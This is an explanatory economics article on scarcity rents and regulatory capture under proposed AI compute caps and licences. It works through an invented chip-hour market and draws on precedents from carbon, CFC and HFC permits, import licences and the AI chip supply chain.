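# Who gains when AI is capped or licensed? Scarcity rents, incumbent advantage and regulatory capture

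## What is a scarcity rent, and how would a limit on AI create one?

A scarcity rent is what someone gains from holding a right that a limit has made scarce, beyond the cost of using that right. In the 1990s, for example, the United States capped the sulphur dioxide that its power stations could emit, and companies could sell their permits to emit it. Fullerton and Metcalf (2002), in *Cap and Trade Policies in the Presence of Monopoly and Distortionary Taxation*, put the price of a one-ton permit at roughly $150 at the end of 1999.

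People have been proposing similar limits for artificial intelligence for several years, and the debate grew in 2026. That summer, more than 1,000 employees of frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached, signed an open letter asking the US government to support work on tools for "pacing" AI (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *How to pace the US frontier*). Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of frontier AI capability. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that no one knows what pacing means in practice, and the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, calls the term vague. Most of this vagueness doesn't matter for working out who gains, which depends on whether a rule leaves companies with fewer rights to proceed than they would like to use.

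### Terms

A cap is a limit on the total quantity of something in a period, such as tons of carbon dioxide or hours of computing. A permit is a right to use one unit of the capped quantity, and its holder can sell it only if the rules allow. A licence is official permission for a firm to carry out an activity at all, such as training or releasing a frontier model. Compute is the processing capacity used to train or run AI, measured in operations or chip-hours.

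A government that sets a cap also has to decide who gets the permits. It can auction them to the highest bidders. According to Rodriguez and Cox's summary, *Plan A*, the AI 2040 scenario, would pay the proceeds of a compute cap to citizens as a dividend. The government can also give permits away. Under grandfathering, existing firms get free permits in proportion to their past use. Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, write this as A = γH, where A is a firm's allowance, H is its historical use and γ is a factor between 0 and 1. Under a benchmark allocation, permits are also free, but the number a firm gets depends on its output multiplied by a standard rate of use. If the standard is 100 chip-hours per unit of output and a firm needs only 80, it has 20 chip-hours' worth of permits left over for every unit it makes.

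Scarcity rent differs from both ordinary profit and monopoly profit. Ordinary profit is the return that keeps a firm's owners from putting their money elsewhere, and economists count it as a cost. Monopoly profit arises when a seller with few or no rivals restricts its own output to raise the price. A scarcity rent can arise without such a seller when the government limits output. Even if a thousand small firms shared a capped market and none could move the price, each permit would still be worth something. Fullerton and Metcalf distinguish scarcity rent from monopoly profit in their model, where profit can come only from the market value of the permits a firm receives or from monopoly.

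### A worked example

The following example uses an imaginary market for AI chip-hours, and all its numbers are invented. A chip-hour is one AI chip running for one hour. Real proposals use nearly the same unit. For example, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that companies report the hours their graphics processors run, converted to hours on one standard chip.

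Developers do their most valuable jobs first, so each extra hour is worth a little less than the one before. If Q is the number of chip-hours they use in a year, in billions, the value of the last one in dollars is

V = 10 − 0.5Q

An hour costs $3 to supply, including an ordinary return for the supplier, and competing suppliers will provide as many hours as anyone wants at that price. With no limit, developers buy until the last hour is worth $3 to them. Setting 10 − 0.5Q equal to 3 gives 14 billion hours.

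Now the government caps use at 10 billion hours and issues that many permits. The last hour used is worth 10 − 0.5 × 10 = $5, and it still costs $3 to supply. A developer without a permit would pay up to $2 for one, so $2 is the permit's price. The scarcity rent is $20 billion a year, which is 10 billion permits at $2 each.

The cap also destroys some value. Four billion hours no longer happen. They would have cost $3 each and been worth between $3 and $5, or $4 on average, so $4 billion of private surplus (the gap between what the hours are worth to their users and what they cost) disappears. On these numbers, the cap is worth having only if it prevents more than $4 billion of harm a year. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) sets up the full comparison for AI, with a regulator who tries to lower the risk of catastrophe while keeping the services that customers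 lose within a fixed limit.

The $20 billion, by contrast, changes hands. With no limit, the users' total surplus is $49 billion (half of 14 billion hours times the $7 gap between value and price on the most valuable hour). The table shows where that $49 billion goes under each policy, in billions of dollars a year. It counts the value of free permits separately from the surplus on using compute, even where one company gets both, so that the columns are comparable.

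| | No limit | Cap, free permits | Cap, auctioned permits | $2 tax |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chip-hours used (billions) | 14 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Surplus on using compute | 49 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Holders of free permits | 0 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Government | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Lost to everyone | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Even free permits raise the cost of an hour, because a developer who uses a permit gives up the chance to sell it for $2. An hour therefore effectively costs that developer $5, $3 in cash plus $2 from the forgone sale, whether or not the permit was free.

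Tightening the cap increases the rent only up to a point. At 7 billion hours, a permit is worth $3.50 and the rent peaks at $24.5 billion, with $12.25 billion of surplus lost. At 4 billion hours, the permit price rises to $5, but the rent falls to $20 billion because there are fewer permits, and the lost surplus grows to $25 billion. A monopolist with the same customers and costs would also choose to sell 7 billion hours and would make the same $24.5 billion. People who held permits only to sell them would therefore choose the monopolist's output if they could set the cap.

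### Why a tax can do the same job

Suppose the government taxes each chip-hour at $2 instead of issuing permits. An hour now costs a developer $5, so developers buy hours until 10 − 0.5Q equals 5, and they again use 10 billion hours. The tax raises the same $20 billion as before, but it is now public revenue.

This result holds generally. In *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), the economist Martin Weitzman showed that with complete knowledge and perfect certainty, controlling a price is formally the same as controlling a quantity. The government and firms can also share the rent. Fullerton and Metcalf point out that giving away half the permits is equivalent to a pollution tax with half the revenue returned as a lump sum. In the chip-hour market, that would leave $10 billion with firms and $10 billion with the government. A government can also give away every permit and later take back part of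 the rent through a tax on profits.

The equivalence between the cap and the tax depends on both certainty and competition. Suppose the government has misjudged demand and the true value of the last hour is 12 − 0.5Q. The cap still holds use at 10 billion hours, but the permit price rises to $4 and the rent doubles to $40 billion. Under the $2 tax, use rises to 14 billion hours and revenue is $28 billion. Now suppose demand is as expected, but one company supplies all the chip-hours and already restricts itself to 7 billion. A cap of 10 billion changes nothing, while a $2 tax reduces the company's supply to 5 billion. Because the AI industry has few leading firms and very uncertain demand, the equivalence is best treated as a starting point.

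Under those conditions, free permits, auctioned permits and a tax lead to the same amount of computing and the same $4 billion loss. The first difference is who gets the $20 billion. Under grandfathering, a company that had used half of the 14 billion hours would receive 5 billion permits, worth $10 billion a year, because it started early. Economists call this a windfall profit, meaning extra profit that a firm earns because a policy raised prices or gave it a valuable right for free. Nothing in the economics entitles the early company to that money. *Pie in the Sky*, a paper on the rent created by the atmosphere's limited capacity to absorb carbon dioxide, describes competing proposals to give that rent to the companies that emit or to citizens in equal shares.

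Firms have reason to compete for a rent that large. Rent-seeking means spending resources to obtain a rent instead of producing something of value, and lobbying for free permits is the usual example. Regulatory capture means steering regulation towards the interests of the regulated industry and away from the public's. A firm can seek rents without capturing a regulator, for instance by hiring lawyers to argue that its past use was larger than the records show.

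### Limits that could create rents in AI

A right is only worth money if the government can stop people who lack it. This is much of the reason why proposals to limit AI so often go through compute. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that governments can detect large-scale computing, measure it and keep people away from the chips, while data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy. Several kinds of limit could make a right scarce:

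- Tradable compute permits: Christoph, in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, proposes a cap on the total compute for high-stakes training runs, with permits that firms can trade and a lighter permit requirement for developers with stronger safeguards.
- Ceilings on the share of compute that goes to research: Larsen and Dean model a cap of 15 per cent on the part of a company's compute that makes its models more capable.
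- Waiting periods between models: Lifland and colleagues suggest letting companies automate AI research only with models that finished training some months earlier, perhaps nine.
- Licences or approval before release: a government can require its permission to train or release a model, or it can license the buyers of chips, as it would under the AI Futures Project's plan according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*.
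- Quotas on chip exports: a government that lets only a certain number of AI chips leave the country gives a value to each permission to export one.

The chip-hour example describes a cap on all compute, so it fits some of these limits better than others. A ceiling on research works differently because it moves compute to other uses. In Larsen and Dean's illustration, a company's research on capabilities falls from 64 to 19 per cent of its compute, and the share that serves customers rises from 19 to 51 per cent. Customers would have more computing available, at least at first, and only research would be scarce. Any rent would have to come from that scarcity, for example from owning a strong model that rivals would now need longer to match.

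Many AI rules create no scarcity rent, or none directly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026), chief executive of Anthropic, a leading AI developer, lists five principles for a law on frontier AI. Three of them (risk assessments, testing and auditing, and evaluators who work inside the company) raise the cost of building a model but don't limit the number of models or the amount of compute. The other two, speed limits and pacing, restrict how fast a company may go. Added costs can still hurt small firms more than large ones, but that is a barrier to entry, which works differently from a permit with a price.

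### Rights that nobody can sell

Most of the limits on the list don't come with a market. A company can't sell its unused research allowance or the months it has already waited. These limits still create a rent. Suppose the government splits the 10 billion chip-hours among developers and forbids trade. Each developer still uses chip-hours worth more than the $3 they cost, and keeps the difference. Economists call the value of one more unit of permission a shadow price, and Fullerton and Metcalf use the term for this case, where a government restricts emissions without letting firms trade. Their earlier paper, *Environmental Controls, Scarcity Rents, and Pre-Existing Distortions* (2001), includes direct limits on quantity among the policies that leave scarcity rents in private hands, alongside some schemes with marketable permits.

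Without trade, the shadow price can differ from firm to firm. A young company might have a job waiting that is worth $8 an hour, while an older one is using its last hours on jobs worth $4. Their shadow prices are $5 and $1. Moving one hour from the older company to the younger would create $4 of value, but the ban on trade prevents it. The regulator also has no market price from which to learn how much the restriction costs or how much holders of the permitted hours make from it.

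A licence for a whole firm is even harder to value. Suppose two companies have the same staff, chips and software, but only one is allowed to train frontier models. If the licensed company earns $6 billion a year more after all its costs, the licence is worth about $6 billion a year to it. Investors would pay for this when they bought the company's shares, so the rent would be part of the share price, with no separate figure for it. Some of the $6 billion might be monopoly profit, though, because when a government issues only a handful of licences, the holders may also compete less hard with one another. Outsiders would find it very difficult to distinguish that profit from the scarcity rent.

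### Limits that don't bind

If the cap in the example were 16 billion hours, 2 billion permits would go unused because developers want only 14 billion. Nobody would pay for a permit, so the rent would be zero. A limit creates no scarcity if it stops no one from doing what they would have done anyway. Something close to this happened in the early years of the European Union's carbon market, when, as Christoph recounts, regulators issued too many permits and the price crashed. Likewise, a 70 per cent ceiling on research compute would have no effect on a company that devotes 64 per cent of its compute to research.

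Weak enforcement has a similar effect. If a developer who runs an hour of compute without a permit pays an average of only 50 cents in fines, no one will pay $2 for the permit. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that a company could get around nearly any restriction on AI research by doing the forbidden work on compute that no one effectively monitors. To the extent that companies can do this, the limit stops constraining them and permits lose their value.

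Chips may also be scarce without any rule. If factories could make only enough for 10 billion hours, an hour would sell for $5 with no cap in place, and chip owners would already be collecting the extra $2. A cap of 10 billion would then add no new rent. A limit that has no effect today can also start to bind later. If the value of the last hour grew from 10 − 0.5Q to 12 − 0.5Q, developers would want 18 billion hours. A cap of 16 billion, which had no effect before, would then make each permit worth $1, and permit holders would gain $16 billion a year in total.

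## Who kept the rents when governments capped pollution and imports?

Governments have created rents like the imaginary $20 billion by limiting carbon dioxide emissions, refrigerants and imports, and economists have measured some of them. Where a government gave the rights away, the companies that received them usually kept most of the value, and their customers paid for it. The clearest exception here is a group of chemicals that the US Congress taxed.

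### European power companies

The European Union opened its carbon market, the Emissions Trading System, in 2005. During the first phase, which ran to 2007, governments issued more than 2.2 billion permits a year, each covering one tonne of carbon dioxide, and gave almost all of them away. Power companies received about 60 per cent. At €20 a permit, roughly the market price in mid-2005, their share was worth about €26 billion a year.

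Free permits raised the price of electricity for the same reason as in the chip-hour market: a company that uses a permit gives up the money it could have made by selling it, which economists call an opportunity cost. Suppose a coal-fired station spends €30 on fuel and other running costs for each megawatt-hour of electricity (an invented figure). *CO2 cost pass-through and windfall profits in the power sector* (Sijm, Neuhoff and Chen, 2006) gives a typical coal station's emissions as 0.85 tonnes per megawatt-hour. If a permit to emit one tonne sells for €20, the owner can either use €17 worth of permits to generate each megawatt-hour or switch the station off and sell them. Running it is worthwhile only if the electricity sells for at least €47. Other owners of coal stations make the same calculation, so the price rises by €17 in any hour when coal power is needed to meet demand. Owners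 who got their permits free keep that €17 as extra profit, while for those who bought permits it only covers what they paid.

Owners of cleaner stations also gain, because they need fewer permits but sell at the same market price as everyone else. A modern gas station emits about 0.48 tonnes per megawatt-hour, so its permits cost €9.60. When coal sets the price, the price rises by €17. The gas station then earns €7.40 more per megawatt-hour even if its owner buys every permit, and a nuclear station, which needs no permits, earns the full €17. When gas sets the price, the price rises by only €9.60, and a coal station whose owner has to buy permits loses €7.40.

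How much of the permit cost really reached the price is an empirical matter. Economists call this share the pass-through: if marginal cost (the cost of one more unit) rises by €10 and the price rises by €8, pass-through is 80 per cent. Sijm and colleagues estimated it for Germany and the Netherlands in 2005, using the prices at which traders sold electricity for delivery the following year. They subtracted fuel costs from the electricity price and fitted the equation

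P − F = α + βC + ε

where P is the electricity price, F the fuel cost, C the cost of the permits needed per megawatt-hour, α a constant and ε the error. The coefficient β is the pass-through. It came out at 60 per cent for German off-peak power, 117 per cent for German peak power, and 78 and 80 per cent for Dutch peak and off-peak power.

The estimate of 117 per cent is probably too high. Gas prices rose sharply that year, and gas-fired power stations set the German price in some peak hours, so the equation probably attributed some of the effect of gas prices to carbon. The Dutch peak estimate was also only 38 per cent when the researchers used data from January to July alone. They also compared German hourly prices from January 2005 to March 2006 with prices in the same hours in 2004, and concluded that German companies had passed on the full cost in that market. They summarise the evidence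 as 60 to 100 per cent, although a working-paper version by Sijm and colleagues puts the lower end at 40 per cent.

Better data came from Spain. For *Pass-Through of Emissions Costs in Electricity Markets* (2013, published in the *American Economic Review* in 2014), Fabra and Reguant had the detailed bids that power companies submitted to the wholesale market, so they could examine how companies priced their permits as well as what happened to the final price. Average pass-through was over 80 per cent, and NBER's *Pass-Through of Emissions Charges in Electricity Markets* (2014) reports that it reached about 100 per cent at times of high demand. Fabra and Reguant attribute the high pass-through to customers who barely cut their use when prices rise, and to frequent auctions that make prices easy to change. The companies had received their permits free, and *Emission Costs in Electricity Markets*,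 published by UC3M, Fabra's university in Madrid, describes the result as a windfall worth 80 per cent of their emissions costs.

Sijm and colleagues estimated the profits with a model of the electricity markets in Belgium, France, Germany and the Netherlands. The table gives the change in the companies' annual profits, in billions of euros, with permits at €20 and 90 per cent of them free. The first column of figures shows the change if the companies had to buy every permit.

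| Assumptions | From higher prices, all permits bought | From free permits | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Many competitors, demand fixed | 5.9 | 7.7 | 13.6 |
| Many competitors, demand falls as prices rise | 1.7 | 6.3 | 8.0 |
| A few powerful producers, demand falls slightly | −0.1 | 6.0 | 5.9 |
| A few powerful producers, demand falls more | −0.5 | 5.3 | 4.8 |

These figures are model estimates rather than measured earnings, and the total varies nearly threefold with the assumptions. The model also leaves out new power stations, which would eventually reduce the gain from higher prices by adding competition. That gain disappears when a few producers dominate the market, but the free permits are worth at least €5.3 billion in every row.

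Sijm and colleagues estimated the windfall in the Netherlands alone at €300–600 million in a representative year, about half the value of the free permits. Long contracts can delay a windfall considerably. The consultancy Frontier Economics had estimated just €19 million for 2005, assuming that companies had sold 90 per cent of that year's power in advance, when carbon prices were low.

IPA Energy Consulting estimated that Britain's power sector gained about £800 million a year, even though it received free permits for only 134 million of the 157 million tonnes it emitted. IPA's model implied that 45 million free permits would have been enough for the sector as a whole to break even. The sector therefore didn't need the other two-thirds of its free permits to avoid a loss, although some coal-heavy companies needed more help than others.

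Companies had some reasons not to charge customers the full value of permits they had received free. If they expected governments to base the next round of free permits on current output, producing more today would earn them permits later, which would push prices down. They also worried about politics. German power prices tracked the carbon price less closely in September 2005, during a public argument over whether companies should charge for free permits, but the companies later resumed charging for them. The EU later moved the power sector to auctioned permits.

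### Ozone-depleting chemicals

The United States faced the same problem in the late 1980s and dealt with it sooner. The Montreal Protocol, a treaty to protect the ozone layer, required it to limit chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in refrigerators and foam packaging, and halons, used in fire extinguishers. In August 1988 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) gave existing producers and importers quotas in proportion to what each had made or imported in 1986.

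The Los Angeles Times' *EPA Urges Curbs on Profits From Ozone Treaty* reported that EPA officials estimated CFC makers could gain $7.2 billion from price rises if the government did nothing more. An official at Du Pont, the largest producer, replied that the company expected no windfall and that a fee would slow its work on substitutes. The EPA worried instead that companies earning a rent on CFCs would have a reason to delay the substitutes.

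The agency nevertheless rejected auctions and fees for the time being. *EPA's Safety Assessment of Substitutes for Ozone-Depleting Chemicals and Legal Issues* (Hembra 1989), testimony from Congress's audit office, gives the agency's reasons. Quotas were clearly lawful and simple to run with so few companies, while a court might rule that a charge on producers was really a tax, which only Congress can impose. Hembra also warned that if a court struck down an auction after it had replaced the quotas, the United States might fail to comply with the treaty. He advised leaving the matter to legislation.

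Congress taxed the chemicals later in 1989. The tax was a base rate, initially $1.37 a pound, multiplied by a factor for how much damage each chemical does to ozone (Fullerton 1996, *Why Have Separate Environmental Taxes?*). The factor was 1 for CFC-12, a common refrigerant, 0.1 for the solvent methyl chloroform and 10 for halon-1301. Congress set the rate to equal the expected gap between the new market price and the cost of production, which is like trying to tax away the whole $2 in the chip-hour example. The tax raised $558 million in 1992, and the base rate had reached $5.35 by 1995.

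To its designers' surprise, producers cut output below their quotas, so the tax limited production instead of the quotas. The same would happen in the chip-hour market if the government issued 10 billion permits and then charged a tax of $2.50 an hour instead of $2. Developers would use only 9 billion hours. With a billion permits unused, the price of a permit would fall to zero and the government would collect the whole rent.

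The tax may not have been the only cause, since Du Pont had already announced that it would stop making CFCs and other firms were switching to substitutes. The $7.2 billion was also a forecast, so producers might have kept more or less than that. But the case shows that a government can set up free quotas quickly and collect the rent later. Congress also applied the tax to imported chemicals and goods made with them, so that domestic producers wouldn't lose sales to untaxed foreign ones.

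### Hydrofluorocarbons

Many users of CFCs eventually switched to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which spare the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. The American Innovation and Manufacturing (AIM) Act of 2020 requires an 85 per cent cut in HFC production and consumption by 2036. According to *IGas Holdings, Inc. v. Environmental Protection Agency* (Pan, 2025), an opinion of a federal appeals court in Washington, the cap was 90 per cent of a baseline until 2023 and is 60 per cent from 2024 to 2028. It then falls in steps to 15 per cent.

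Within the cap, the EPA gives companies permits, called allowances, according to their past market share. It averages each company's three highest years of production or imports between 2011 and 2019, then divides that average by the sum of all companies' averages. If a company's average was 6 million units and all companies' averages added up to 300 million, it would get 2 per cent of the general pool. When the cap tightens, the company gets the same percentage of a smaller pool.

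The choice of years disadvantages companies that grew late, because a firm that expanded in 2020 gets no credit for it. A firm whose sales peaked in 2012 still gets credit for that year, even if it has since shrunk. The EPA justified stopping at 2019 by arguing that the pandemic had distorted trade in 2020 and 2021, and that companies might have stockpiled HFCs in those years because they expected the law.

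New firms had limited access to allowances. ACHR News' *EPA Issues HFC Refrigerant Allowances for 2022* reports that the EPA set some aside for new entrants and for small importers that it identified late. According to AHRI (2023), the trade association for makers of heating and cooling equipment, the EPA took these from the general pool and returned any unused ones to existing firms in proportion to their shares. The 2025 allowances went to past producers and importers and to entrants that the EPA had admitted on 31 March 2022, according to ACHR News' *EPA Issues HFC Allowances and Penalties for 2025*. Anyone else could buy from a holder, but the seller had to give up an extra 5 per cent of the amount traded, which was cancelled, so a firm that sold 100 allowances gave up 105.

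Two companies challenged the formula for 2024 to 2028. IGas, which supplies refrigerants for existing equipment, wanted the EPA to count 2020 because its part of the market had grown recently. RMS of Georgia, which trades as Choice Refrigerants, argued that Congress had unconstitutionally given away its power to make law by telling the EPA to hand out allowances without saying who should get them. Two trade associations whose members produce and import HFCs joined the case on the EPA's side.

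On 1 August 2025 the court rejected both challenges. Pan found that the EPA could reasonably treat 2020 as an unusual year and prefer a formula that didn't disrupt the market. On the constitutional challenge, the court held that Congress had given the EPA enough guidance by modelling the law on the earlier programme for ozone-depleting chemicals, which based allocations on past market share. The appeals court refused to rehear the case in September 2025, and the Supreme Court declined to take Choice's appeal on 22 June 2026, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *IGas Holdings, Inc. v. EPA*. The Supreme Court's refusal leaves the ruling in place without endorsing its reasoning. Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Skips Challenge to Federal Agency Power* (2026) notes that a win for Choice could have sharply limited how much authority Congress can give agencies.

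Choice described HFCs as a multibillion-dollar market and complained that the EPA had given more than 20 per cent of Choice's market share to others. We can't work out the size of the rent from either figure, and it is much less well measured here than in European electricity. But the allocation rule is unusually clear. It favours firms with a history in the market, and American courts have now let it stand.

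### Import licences in India and Turkey

In all these cases firms received their permits without competing for them. Anne Krueger (1974), in *The Political Economy of the Rent-Seeking Society*, asked what happens when firms have to compete. India and Turkey required import licences, and officials issued far fewer than importers wanted.

For India in 1964, Krueger valued import licences at 75 per cent of the value of imports, a cautious figure because an official committee on corruption had reported that licences were worth between 100 and 500 per cent of their face value. Her estimate put the rents from these licences at about 10.3 billion rupees, or 5 per cent of national income. Rents from other controls, such as those on credit and railway space, raised the total to 7.3 per cent.

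Krueger estimated Turkey's licence rents from the prices of a sample covering about a tenth of imports in 1968. The goods cost 547 million lira on arrival and 1,443 million after duties and other charges, and they sold wholesale for 3,568 million. She allowed wholesalers a 50 per cent mark-up for their own costs, which left 1,404 million lira as the value of the licences, more than two and a half times the price of the goods on arrival. Imports were 6 per cent of national income, so at the same ratio licence rents for the whole country would have been about 15 per cent of that income. If wholesalers needed a 100 per cent mark-up, the estimate would fall by half, to about 7.5 per cent.

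Licence holders didn't necessarily keep all of this, because they had spent money to get the licences. Where officials allotted licences according to factory capacity, for example, a company could gain by building capacity it didn't need. Krueger argued that if anyone may compete for a rent, people will keep spending until competing is no more profitable than ordinary business. In the extreme case, they use up resources worth as much as the rent. The chip-hour cap would then cost the economy $24 billion a year instead of $4 billion, and the companies would keep little of the rent.

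### Why leaving the rent with companies can cost more

Even if nobody spends anything to win the permits, giving them away can do more economic harm than selling them. Fullerton and Metcalf explained why in their 2001 paper on scarcity rents. Most governments tax wages, which discourages some people from working. A cap on emissions raises prices, so an hour's pay buys less, and that discourages work a little further. A government that collects the rent by selling permits can use it to cut the tax on wages and undo much of this damage, which it can't do if companies keep the rent.

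Suppose each dollar raised by a wage tax costs the economy an extra 30 cents in lost work (an invented figure, like the rest of the chip-hour market). A government that auctions its permits for $20 billion can cut wage taxes by the same amount and save the economy $6 billion. Giving the permits away forgoes that saving, which is larger than the cap's direct cost of $4 billion. The saving depends on how the government uses the money. A dividend to every citizen, as in *Plan A*, would spread the rent widely but wouldn't make work more rewarding.

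Fullerton and Metcalf mainly argued that the extra cost comes from rents left in private hands, and only indirectly from the lack of revenue. For example, a rule that limits pollution per unit of output raises no revenue, but it can avoid the extra cost because it need not create a scarcity rent.

### What carries over to AI

The initial allocation mattered most in these markets, and that lesson applies to AI. If a government gave developers compute permits based on past use, those permits would be valuable whatever happened to the price of the developers' services. Choosing the base years would be even more contentious than it was for HFCs, because AI companies' compute use changes much faster than refrigerant sales. Using old data would reward firms that have since fallen behind, while using recent data would reward whoever had bought the most chips. If companies guessed the dates in advance,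 they would also have a reason to run as many chips as possible before the period closed.

Whether customers would pay is harder to say. A European power station uses up permits with every megawatt-hour, so the price of a permit becomes part of the cost of each sale. A cap on all compute would work similarly, since a developer would use up permits with every answer to a customer. But if permits covered only training runs, answering one more question would use no further permits, and their cost needn't appear in the price. Prices would then rise mainly if the limit left customers with fewer good models to choose from.

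AI customers also have more ways to respond to higher prices than households do with electricity. They can use a smaller model or ask fewer questions, and some could run a downloaded model themselves. But a company with a clearly better model might be able to raise its prices a lot. Market power can either reduce or increase the share of a cost that firms pass on. In the chip-hour example, a monopolist facing a $2 tax raises its price by only $1, but Sijm and colleagues note that with a differently shaped demand curve, powerful firms pass on more of a cost than competitive ones would. The 80 per cent figure from Spanish electricity is therefore not a reliable estimate for chatbots.

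The electricity comparison is probably weakest on foreign competition. Power companies sell mostly to nearby customers, and their nearby rivals were under the same carbon cap. Even so, in the model of Sijm and colleagues, two Dutch companies lost sales to less carbon-intensive producers across the border and would have made losses if they had bought their permits. AI services cross borders far more easily than electricity. If only one country capped compute, its developers might have to match the prices of foreign rivals that needed no permits. They would still own any permits they had received free, but they couldn't count on charging customers for them. The United States could protect its chemical makers by taxing imports because chemicals arrive at a port, but a government would find it much harder to tax the computing behind an answer from an overseas data centre.

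## Who along the AI supply chain would collect the rent?

The company that owns a permit may not end up with its value. In the chip-hour market, a permit is worth $2 because the last hour of computing is worth $5 and costs $3. If the seller of computing raised its price to $4, developers would pay only $1 for a permit, and the seller would get the other dollar. Economists use the term incidence for who actually gains or loses from a policy, regardless of who holds the permit or pays the tax on paper.

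The rent tends to go to whoever controls something the limit makes scarce and others can't easily replace. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, model a similar outcome for the whole economy. Once AI can do every essential task in their model, income flows towards the slowest-growing input that production needs, which they expect to be physical capital such as computers and robots. Under a binding cap on compute, that input would be permission to use the computers.

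A limit on one input also changes demand for the others. Under a cap on chip-hours, an engineer who can train the same model with half the chip-hours would be more valuable, because the employer would need fewer permits. A company that installs cooling systems would lose sales, because fewer chips would be running.

### The supply chain

Many companies help supply AI computing, and several of them have few rivals. Nvidia, an American company, designs graphics processing units, the most common type of AI chip. The OECD's *Competition in artificial intelligence infrastructure* (2025) puts Nvidia's share of the market for graphics processing units used in AI at over 80 per cent. Nvidia has no factories of its own. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, said in 2024 that 99 per cent of the world's AI chips were made with its technology. Manufacturers of the latest chips depend on ASML, a Dutch company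 and the only supplier of the machines that print the finest circuits.

AI chips also need fast memory, and three companies (SK hynix, Samsung and Micron) make most of the world's memory chips. Data-centre owners house the finished machines, and cloud companies, which are often the same firms, rent out time on them. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together have more than 60 per cent of the world cloud market. AI developers rent or own the computing, hire skilled staff to build models with it, and sell the results.

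Any of these companies could try to take a share of the rent, but some are much more likely to succeed than others. A developer can move to another cloud company, at some cost, while a manufacturer of advanced chips has no alternative to ASML.

### When the chip seller takes the rent

Suppose one company supplies all the chips in the imaginary market. Until now it has charged $3 an hour, because low prices attract customers and discourage rivals. The government then issues 10 billion permits. Developers will buy 10 billion hours at any price up to $5, so the seller can now raise its price to $5 without losing sales. The table shows what happens as it raises its price, with totals in billions of dollars a year.

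| Price of a chip-hour | Price of a permit | Chip seller's gain | Value of all permits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $3 | $2 | 0 | 20 |
| $4 | $1 | 10 | 10 |
| $5 | $0 | 20 | 0 |

At $5, the seller takes the whole $20 billion and the permits become worthless. Developers who received them free gain nothing, and a government that auctioned them would raise no money. A $2 tax would protect the public's share better. If the seller raised its price to $5 before tax, developers would pay $7 an hour and buy only 6 billion hours, but the government would still collect $12 billion.

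The seller can do this only if developers have no alternative supplier. If a rival could supply hours at $4, the seller couldn't charge much more, and permit holders would keep about $10 billion. With several competing suppliers, the price would stay at $3. Something must also have held the seller's price down before the cap, since the cap wouldn't affect a monopolist already selling only 7 billion hours.

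Nvidia meets these conditions in part. Most developers' software runs on CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, which makes it hard to switch to other chips. But its largest customers have alternatives. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta all design their own AI chips, although the OECD says these have typically been available only through each company's own cloud. The biggest cloud and internet companies provided $60.1 billion of Nvidia's $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue in the quarter covered by secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Nvidia would probably find it easier to collect the rent from a young developer than from Google.

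### Railroads and low-sulphur coal

Economists have looked for this kind of capture in the American sulphur dioxide programme. Power companies needed fewer permits if they burned low-sulphur coal from the Powder River Basin in Wyoming and Montana, which two railroads carried. Busse and Keohane, in *Market effects of environmental regulation* (2007), found that the railroads set prices according to a plant's location and whether the programme covered it. Prices rose at plants in the programme relative to others, especially at those near the coal. In another version of the study, the increases occurred within about 1,000 miles of the mines, and prices fell at regulated plants farther away.

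Gerking and Hamilton disagree in *What Explains the Increased Utilization of Powder River Basin Coal*. They studied 353 shipping routes from 1988 to 1999 and found that, after allowing for distance, plants with regulated units paid no higher freight rates than others. If rates rose near the mines and fell far away, the changes could partly cancel out in an average, which might explain some of the disagreement. The case shows that a supplier could plausibly capture the rent, but economists haven't agreed that this happened.

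The rent from this coal was split several ways even before the cap. Atkinson and Kerkvliet (1986) estimated that railroads and coal producers each captured about 23 per cent of it, the power companies that bought the coal 47 per cent and the state 7 per cent. A split is also the most likely outcome in AI if both the chip seller and the permit holders have some bargaining power, because a developer needs both chips and permits to use either.

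To take a customer's rent, a supplier also has to know roughly how large it is. Hughes and Lange (2018), in *Who (Else) Benefits from Electricity Deregulation?*, tested whether railroads used information from wholesale electricity markets to charge power stations more when the stations could afford it. Hughes and Lange used natural gas prices as a guide to what coal-fired stations were earning. When gas prices rose, coal prices rose by about 2 per cent at deregulated stations and barely moved at regulated ones. A public market in compute permits would give chip sellers even better information, because they could see from the permit price how much more developers could pay.

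### Where scarcity profits go in 2026

AI computing is already scarce without a cap, and company accounts give some idea of who benefits. In the quarter ending 25 October 2026, Nvidia had operating income of $77.5 billion on revenue of $115.8 billion, or 67 cents of every dollar after paying for production, research and other running costs.

SK hynix kept even more, with a third-quarter operating profit of 83.3 trillion won ($62.8 billion) on revenue of 104.6 trillion won, a margin of 80 per cent (SK hynix, 2026). *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil* (Nam, 2026) reports that revenue had risen 328 per cent in a year and operating profit 632 per cent, which implies a margin of about 47 per cent a year earlier. Telecompaper's *SK Hynix posts record operating profit on AI demand* attributes the growth to higher prices and sales of more valuable products. Profits have also risen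 sharply at the other two large memory makers, according to MarketWatch's *SK Hynix delivered on third-quarter results* (2026).

Nvidia's profits look less like a scarcity rent than SK hynix's do. Nvidia's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of making its products, was 74.8 per cent, up from 73.4 per cent a year earlier, when its revenue was half as large. A margin that steady suggests a lasting advantage over rivals, along with a return on past research. SK hynix's margin jumped as memory ran short, as expected when buyers compete for a fixed supply. But accounts can't separate the two kinds of profit exactly, and SK hynix was also selling better products than the year before.

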